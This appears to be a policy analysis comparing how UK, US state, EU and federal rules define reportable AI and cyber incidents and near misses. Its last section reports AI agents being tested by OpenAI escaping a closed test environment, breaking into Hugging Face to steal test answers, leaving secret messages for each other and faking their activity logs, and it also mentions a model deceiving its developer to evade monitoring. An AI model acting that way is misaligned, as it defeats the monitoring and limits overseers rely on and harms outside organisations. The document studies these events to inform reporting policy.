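Attacks were increasing at the time, which should have pushed reports up regardless of the threshold. Pinsent Masons cites World Economic Forum figures showing that ransomware attacks rose by 151% in 2021. But providers that could not assess an incident's impact were still exempt, and there was still confusion over which companies the Regulations cover.

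The national total of NIS reports rose from 12 in 2020 to 22 in 2021, before two regulators' lower thresholds took effect. Those regulators received only six mandatory reports between them in 2024, so the lower thresholds can explain at most a small part of the increase since 2020.

### From actual impact to "capable of having" an impact

Ofcom and the ICO changed the figures but kept the underlying tests. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, organisations would also have to report incidents "capable of having" a significant impact, not only those that have already had one. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, describes this as bringing near misses into the reporting duty.

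Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, gives two examples of what the wider test would catch. One is a ransomware infection that has impaired systems while the attackers wait for payment, and the other is pre-positioning, in which attackers establish covert access for later use. DSIT also points to the danger of pre-positioning, citing Volt Typhoon, a group acting for China that has targeted American energy, transport and water companies and may be preparing for later attacks on them.

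The hypothetical intrusion into a water company's control network, which the continuity test misses, would probably become reportable, because the intruders could have cut off customers' water. It is less clear whether the July 2026 attack on a small generator would be reportable. Even if the reporting duty covered the operator, losing such a small plant could hardly disrupt the grid. The operator might still have to report the attack if the attackers could have reached larger sites by the same route.

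Not every near miss would qualify. Business Quarter describes the Bill as covering significant incidents that affect the security of systems, so an attack that a firewall stops at the edge of the network may still fall outside it. The word "capable" is also open to interpretation. Many intruders could do serious damage given enough time and skill, so an operator might reasonably ask whether the damage must have been likely or merely possible. Regulators would presumably have to settle this in guidance, as they did with "significant".

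The test has changed since the government introduced the Bill. In September, Howse (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026) reported that government amendments would broaden it further by requiring providers to consider more data. Commentary on the original text, including Shelby's guide from March 2026, may therefore understate how much organisations would have to report.

Intrusions that nobody notices would go unreported even under a wider test, and attackers who are pre-positioning try to stay hidden. In the formula from the first section, the Bill would raise *t*, the share of incidents above the threshold, but *d* would probably fall because many of the added incidents would be harder to detect than a hospital's systems going down.

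### Reports within 24 and 72 hours

Organisations currently have up to 72 hours to report an incident. The Bill would require them to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter, the first notification need only identify the organisation, the affected service and the incident. The fuller report would describe the incident's nature, consequences and potential impact, as far as the organisation knows them.

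The shorter deadline may itself increase the number of reports. After one day, an operator often cannot tell how far an intruder got, and a cautious one will notify the regulator of incidents that turn out to be minor. A count of notifications would then overstate the number of significant incidents, unless regulators separated out those that still met the threshold at 72 hours.

The NCSC would receive each report at the same time as the regulator, which would help it respond. Officials could also match NIS reports to the NCSC's own incidents one by one and count directly how many of its significant incidents had gone unreported under the mandatory duty.

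Data centre operators, digital service providers and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT systems) would also have to identify and notify the customers that an incident had probably harmed. Some customers are themselves operators of essential services, so they may learn of incidents they would otherwise have missed and report the effects on their own services.

### How many extra reports to expect

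DSIT estimates that the Bill would add 863 organisations to the 1,128 already covered, an increase of about three-quarters. They comprise 788 managed service providers, 64 data centre operators and 11 large load controllers, which remotely adjust the electricity use of smart appliances. To work out the cost of reporting, DSIT assumes that each new organisation would report 7 incidents a year, or 16 for a data centre operator, because the definition of a reportable incident for data centres is wider. Multiplying these out gives

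(799 × 7) + (64 × 16) = 6,617

reports a year from the new organisations alone. DSIT's low and high assumptions give about 1,600 and 18,300.

These numbers are almost certainly far too high. DSIT says it calculated the rates by dividing the yearly number of incidents under the current Regulations by the number of regulated organisations. But 22 incidents among 1,128 organisations is about 0.02 each, and even the 103 reports in 2024 come to only 0.09 each. At a rate of seven, the organisations already covered would be sending regulators nearly 7,900 reports a year.

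At the actual rate for 2024, the 863 new organisations would make about 79 reports a year under the present test. Even that may be an overestimate, because most of them are managed service providers, which probably resemble digital service providers more than hospitals. At the digital providers' rate, all 863 would make about eight reports a year.

Neither figure accounts for the "capable of having" test. The best available guide to its effect is the reports that organisations already make voluntarily. Four authorities received 83 reports in 2024, of which 21 fell within the duty. If the wider test had covered all the others, the mandatory count would have risen about fourfold, but the authorities would have received no new information. To find out whether the Bill brings in new information, a later review would need to compare the total number of reports, including voluntary ones, before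 and after the change.

The increase could exceed fourfold if there are many incidents that operators have not disclosed. DSIT argues that there are, and cites a survey in which 43% of UK businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. The survey is weak evidence because it covers businesses in general and counts even minor breaches and attacks. DSIT also cites a 2021 Sky News story about nine cyberattacks on the transport sector, which is more relevant because none of the nine had been reported under the mandatory rules.

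DSIT also expects the Bill to cost already covered organisations about £12 million a year, mainly because of the new reporting timeline. It estimates that one report costs a newly covered organisation £89, for just under two hours of staff time. At that price, £12 million would pay for roughly 135,000 reports. So DSIT must expect either far more reports than regulators have ever received or much more work on each one.

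### What else the Bill would change

Any rise in reports after the Bill takes effect will be difficult to attribute to the threshold, because the Bill also brings in 863 new organisations. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, companies whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential or digital service. DSIT estimates that there would be between 56 and 130 of these, extrapolating from what two regulators told it.

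Designating suppliers would close a gap in reporting. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the NHS, led hospitals to postpone about 11,000 appointments and procedures. A designated supplier would have to report such an attack itself, and it could tell the regulator much more about the cause than its customers could. But the hospitals would presumably still report the effects on their patients, so one attack could be counted several times.

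The maximum penalty would also increase, from £17 million to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Shelby. For a large company, this makes it riskier not to report, but also riskier to reveal poor security. The change could therefore raise or lower *r*, the share of reportable incidents that organisations report.

The EU has made a similar set of changes all at once through NIS2, the directive that replaced the one behind the UK Regulations. NIS2 also covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage to others. According to Shelby, it applies to about 160,000 organisations in 17 sectors, including food and manufacturing, which the UK Bill leaves out. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report after a month. A rise in European reports would therefore reflect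 wider coverage as well as the lower threshold, and comparing it with the UK's would first require separating out the sectors that both laws cover.

### The Bill's progress and the AI amendment

The Bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The government introduced it in the House of Commons in November 2025. UK Parliament's official list of the Bill's versions, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, includes a House of Lords text from June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would take up the Commons' changes on 7 December. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that, shortly before the November vote, a Lords committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation and give regulators enough resources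 to enforce it.

AI entered the Bill late. On 12 October 2026 the minister for AI told Parliament that the government was considering the reporting of near misses and how the regime could deal better with loss of control, meaning AI systems that act beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, instead reads the new clause as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would need further regulations, on which the government has promised to consult industry. Until ministers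 write them, a frontier developer cannot know whether it will have to report incidents in the UK, or how serious an incident would have to be before it must be reported.

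## What current AI laws require developers to report

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require frontier developers to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. Each law has a significance threshold, mostly based on deaths, injuries and damage, whereas the UK's continuity test measures interruptions to a service. With few exceptions, the duty arises only after the harm has happened.

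### The four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company must report a critical safety incident involving such a model to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law recognises four kinds:

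1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its output), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

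Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has come to harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it unless the theft led to an injury. Even if someone later used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer might never connect the injury with the theft, because the thieves would be running the model on their own computers. The UK's continuity test leaves a similar gap, since it does not cover intrusions that don't interrupt a service.

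SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes even one bodily injury, but not one that causes only financial damage, however large. The law does not define "loss of control", so if a robot running a frontier model injured a worker after misreading an instruction, the developer might call that an ordinary error and not report it.

### How large a catastrophe must be

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

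- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the harm reaches those figures. On that reading, a cyberattack that an AI system carried out by itself would not qualify if it did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody. But the text does not explicitly require the harm to be that large, so a cautious developer might report the attack anyway.

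The list of conduct leaves out some disasters. If a model gave dangerous advice about drug doses and 60 patients died, the developer would probably have no duty under SB 53 to report the deaths, because the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and careless advice is not murder or assault.

The words "single incident" narrow the trigger further. If a model tricked 100,000 people into handing over $20,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold. It is unclear whether these would count as one incident or 100,000. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists counting harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

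### When a model deceives its developer

The deception trigger is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that it can make an event reportable before any harm occurs. But an event must meet several conditions to qualify.

One condition is that the deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only some tests. If a company tests whether a model will switch off its own monitoring, and the model does so, the company need not report it. If the model hides its actions from the same monitoring during a test of its programming skills, the exclusion as worded does not apply, because the company designed that test to measure something else. The legislature presumably wanted to avoid receiving large numbers of reports from routine safety tests or discouraging companies from running them.

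The behaviour must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. A model that fakes a test result to make its code look finished has deceived its developer, but few people would connect this with 50 deaths. The developer has to decide when such behaviour is serious enough, and the law contains no figures or examples to help. The deception must also be against "the frontier developer", so deceiving a customer or an outside laboratory that is testing the model may not count.

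A developer also cannot report deception it does not detect, so the most successful attempts will be missing from any count. In the formula from the first section, *d* is likely to be low for the events this trigger covers.

The other kinds of critical safety incident have no exclusion for testing. SB 53 requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the reporting rules clearly extend to models that the public cannot use. Incidents early in training may not be covered, since a model whose training has not yet used 10²⁶ operations may not count as a frontier model. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, treats training, evaluation and internal use as weak points in the present rules. In California, the weakness comes more from the harm requirement than from where the incident happens, because a failure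 inside a developer's own systems rarely injures anyone.

### Deadlines in California and what happens to a report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already be one of the four kinds. Unless the model has deceived its developer, someone must normally have been hurt before the rule applies, so a developer that saw a lethal accident coming would have no duty under it to warn anyone. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the rule more broadly, as covering any accident that poses an imminent risk.

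The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether internal use was involved. SB 53 does not require developers to report the cause, which other developers would most need to know. UK health officials lacked this information even for ransomware attacks on hospitals.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* introduces a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use to report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The law encourages voluntary reports about models too small to be frontier models, but does not do the same for lesser incidents at the largest models. Northern Ireland's NIS form, by contrast, invites operators to report near misses.

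Cal OES may still learn of some near misses through developers' risk assessments. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send it a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Such an assessment should consider the risk of a model circumventing oversight, so it might mention an attempt to do so. But the developer decides what goes into the summary and is not legally required to list events.

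Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will learn little from them. The codified text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to publish anonymised and aggregated information about incidents every year from 1 January 2027. These summaries could eventually give researchers an official count like the UK's 30, but no count of incidents below the threshold to compare it with.

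The California Legislature wanted reports to help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, likewise describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and adds that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. But a duty that usually applies only after someone is injured will produce this evidence late, and if the law works as intended and disasters are rare, it will produce hardly any.

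### New York and Illinois from January 2027

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference for reporting is the deadline. The codified version, the New York Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

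The reporting period also starts at a different point, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion until an internal investigation ends. In California, a company could more easily argue that it had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident while it was still working out what had happened.

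New York originally went further. The first version its governor signed required developers to report "safety incidents". The National Law Review described these as including events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a frontier model acting autonomously. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. That casualty figure is higher than California's, but the harm did not have to happen. A model's escape or the theft of its weights could have been reportable if it showed that such harm had become more likely.

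A chapter amendment, a follow-up law that revises a newly signed one, removed this trigger. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

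A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the leading developers are far larger. Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure, because New York requires all frontier developers to report but its section on penalties mentions only large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York may have more room than California to refine its threshold. Its new office can make rules, so it might be able to explain what counts as loss of control, much as UK regulators used figures to define "significant". California's reporting section provides for regulations only on the recognition of federal rules.

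Illinois became the third state to adopt this model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the same four kinds of incident. A developer must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe that it occurred.

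SB 315 also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit, which the bill's text made annual from 2028. Auditors would check whether the developer follows the rules on its published safety framework, including its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore find an incident that the developer had missed or kept quiet about. Audits could raise *d* and *r*, the shares of reportable incidents that companies detect and report, but they would not change the threshold.

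### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. According to the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an event or malfunction counts if an AI system causes one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
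- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These harms must also have happened, but they can be much smaller than a catastrophe under California's law. One death is enough, even if the model wasn't attacking anyone or evading control. The case of the 60 patients who followed bad advice would probably count in the EU but not in California. A $900 million cyberattack might also count only in the EU, if the losses qualify as harm to property. Discrimination by an AI system can be reportable even if it causes no physical or financial damage.

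The AI Act's test for infrastructure disruption is in one respect harder to meet than the UK's continuity test, because the disruption must be irreversible. If an AI fault closed a major trauma centre's emergency department for four hours, the English NIS guidance would call for a report, but the AI Act's infrastructure test would probably not be met, because the department reopened. A report under the Act would then depend on whether any patients had suffered serious harm.

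Article 55 of the Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act backs this duty with fines but sets no deadline in days. A regulator can still find that a delay was undue, but it would have to argue each case on its facts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) goes a little far in arguing that a duty without a stated period can never be breached.

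Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, applies the same deadlines to a further group of providers, who report directly to the AI Office.

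The definition refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates companies that provide *models*. The definition does not exclude testing, but a developer might argue that a model still under internal evaluation is not yet part of a system. That argument would be weaker for an agent with tools and internet access, which looks like a system in any ordinary sense.

### Cybersecurity breaches and near misses under the Code of Practice

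The European Commission has tried to widen the definition without changing the Act. Its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act, also treats these breaches as serious incidents. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. Its other deadlines are two, ten and 15 days, the same as in Article 73.

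A developer that signed the Code should therefore report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office even if nobody is hurt, although SB 53 would not require a report to California. If the developer refused to report to the AI Office, the Commission would have to show that the theft fell within the Act's own definition, which does not mention cybersecurity. The UK's NIS regulators face a similar difficulty where their guidance goes further than the Regulations.

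The Code also defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues found that it does not require developers to report them the way they report incidents. The developer must first consider whether the near miss is relevant to its case for the model's safety. It has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined that case. The AI Office would then learn of the near miss soonest through an update to the developer's safety framework or to its report on the model.

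An advantage of this route is that an update to the safety case must address what the near miss implies about the model, which a short incident notice may not do. But if the developer concludes that its safety case still holds, the AI Office is not told about the near miss and cannot check that conclusion. It also cannot notice when several developers have had the same kind of near miss, each of which seemed minor on its own.

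### Federal guidance in the United States

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no US federal law clearly required companies to report that an AI system had broken out of its test environment. As of early December, none of the several frontier AI bills in Congress had become law.

In October the White House's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should tell the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. No legislation backs this demand, so a company that stays silent breaks no reporting rule, though it may have other good reasons to comply, such as keeping the government as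 a customer.

Federal agencies have also defined AI incidents much more broadly than any of the state laws do. The national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits or the operator's ability to oversee it. Such an incident need not affect anyone outside the company, and it can happen during development, evaluation or use.

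A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition covers events a step further from harm than those "capable of having" a significant impact under the UK Bill, because the control incident might itself have harmed nobody.

The definition also addresses a problem with applying the NIS Regulations to AI, since they cover only events that damage a system's security. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that in a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble and may be undamaged. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident even if every computer involved is working normally. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, which they do not treat as primarily control incidents.

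The ten practices, which include notifying the government, are all voluntary. Even this definition contains the word "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. If Congress made the guidance mandatory, someone would still have to decide which uninstructed actions were serious enough to report.

The state laws could give the guidance some legal force. California, New York and Illinois all let officials recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it breaks state law if it fails to meet that standard. It is unclear whether the October guidance would qualify, since officials would have to decide that it sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers would also have little reason to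 choose a wider duty over their existing narrow one.

### What California announced in November 2026

On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. It refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms.

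Developers must still report the same four kinds of critical safety incident, under the same 15-day limit, until the legislature amends the law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If California replaced its definition, New York and Illinois would have to decide whether to follow, since their laws copy it.

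### How the triggers compare

| Regime | Harm realised or possible | Kind of harm | Testing | Who judges first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK NIS Regulations, regulation 11 | Realised, though some guidance adds potential harm | Interruption of an essential service | No specific rule | Operator, with regulator's guidance | 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Realised, except for deception | Death or bodily injury; for catastrophic risks, over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Included, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
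| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Developer, under a "reasonable belief" standard | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Realised | Death, health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Not excluded | Provider | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Realised; near misses only if they undermine the safety case | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Not excluded | Provider | 2 to 15 days |
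| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Possible harm is enough | Breach of the operator's limits or oversight | Included | Developer | None with legal force |

The AI laws name frontier developers directly, so coverage (*c*) is high for the companies that train the largest models, whereas it is close to zero under the NIS Regulations. But the American state laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. A single excess death can trigger a report in English health care, while a developer could comply with SB 53 for years without sending Cal OES anything.

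The binding laws also depend on harm that a developer may have trouble detecting. A hospital knows when its emergency department has closed, but a developer may never learn what happened to someone who received bad advice from its model. In all three American states, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a duty to report near misses

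These gaps also exist outside the places where frontier developers have their headquarters. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries, including the UK, Japan, India and Brazil, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China. None of the 20 jurisdictions had a binding requirement to report near misses.

Duties to report actual harm were scarce too. The survey recorded 27 provisions that required or recommended some form of incident reporting, and 19 of those set no consequence for failing to report. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, apply the EU's. Outside the EU, no binding duty in force required companies that provide AI models to report serious AI incidents. The paper is a working draft and its counts depend on how the researchers classified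 each provision, but the finding that no binding duty covered near misses depends less on interpretation.

Two documents ask for reports before harm has occurred, the EU's Code of Practice and South Korea's guidance for its financial sector, and neither is binding. The Korean guidance asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has happened or may happen. Its trigger is simpler and wider than the Code's because the company does not first have to judge whether the event undermines a safety case. But the guidance applies to financial companies, not to the developers of the models they use.

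SB 53, which the survey did not cover, is a partial exception. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires reports of near misses. That is generally right, but California does require reports of one type, in which a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, if it is serious enough.

The survey is also relevant to the UK's plan to handle AI incidents through its cybersecurity regime. Several countries collect AI reports through channels built for other purposes, such as reporting cyberattacks or financial crime. Schwab and colleagues warn that these channels usually keep their original triggers, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach or service outage. Israel avoided this in its anti-money-laundering rules by telling companies to report suspicions that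 arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. If ministers add AI to the NIS regime, they would similarly need to write a trigger for AI failures, because even the Bill's wider test requires an incident that affects the security of a system.

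## The AI incidents of 2026 tested against the thresholds

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or visiting websites. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped this environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

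The public first heard about the breach from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Later details came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI let the investigators study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Outsiders therefore don't know how long OpenAI knew about the problem before it told anyone.

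### Why California required no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That defence is reasonable for ordinary incidents. If a criminal steals an employee's password at an AI company, the state would learn nothing about the company's models from a report, and Cal OES could easily receive more such reports than it could read. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack. A law can exclude stolen passwords and still cover attacks by a company's own models.

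Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with each of SB 53's four triggers. Three require harm that did not happen, since nobody was hurt and losses were far below $1 billion. That left the deception trigger, which applies only if the breach meets every part of it.

One requirement is that the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish the task. METR's report partly resolved this in late August, about two weeks after the hearing. It found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clear example of using deceptive techniques against a developer's monitoring.

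The exclusion for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" probably would not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One could reply that the breach was evidence of what the models would do without instructions, as well as what they could do, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered on a real company. Whether that makes a catastrophe "materially" more likely is a matter of judgement.

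A differently worded trigger might have covered the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. New York's original RAISE Act might have too, but the state removed the act's broader trigger less than four months before the breach became public.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The breach illustrates why, because if even this incident was not reportable, a developer that follows the law and one that ignores it could both have sent Cal OES no reports.

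California had other ways to investigate. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state demanded information after a series of incidents. A subpoena can obtain far more than the short description that SB 53 requires, but officials can issue one only once they know about an incident. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law.

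### What the EU's AI Office received

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news on 14 October that the AI Office had found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had asked both companies for more. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

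The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security topic included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

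It is unclear whether the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents were part of the August round. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October and adds that the European Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta's statement on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation was therefore slightly premature. If the Commission finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine that company up to 3% of yearly sales.

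The AI Office was in a better position than Cal OES because it had a report to follow up, but it had to make further requests to learn enough. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident. A regulator that counted only reports received would record the Hugging Face breach as a reporting success and miss that the initial report was insufficient.

### Whether the AI Act required OpenAI's report

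Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the harms the Act lists. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required a report.

Fischer and Presta cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) to support their view that OpenAI had no duty to report this incident. But the article's summary states that the incident "was reportable under the EU AI Act" and that future ones may not be. The article therefore supports the broader worry that the definition is too narrow, but not their view of this incident.

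The wording could support both positions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. Hugging Face presumably had to spend money investigating and repairing its systems, and a lawyer could call that harm to property, but it is less obvious that the harm was serious. If the agents had exposed personal data, the breach might have infringed fundamental rights, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none.

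OpenAI had a reason to report even if the Act did not require it to. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to reporting cyber incidents by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI's filing is therefore poor evidence of what it thought the Act required. In the terms used for the UK, it may have been a below-threshold report.

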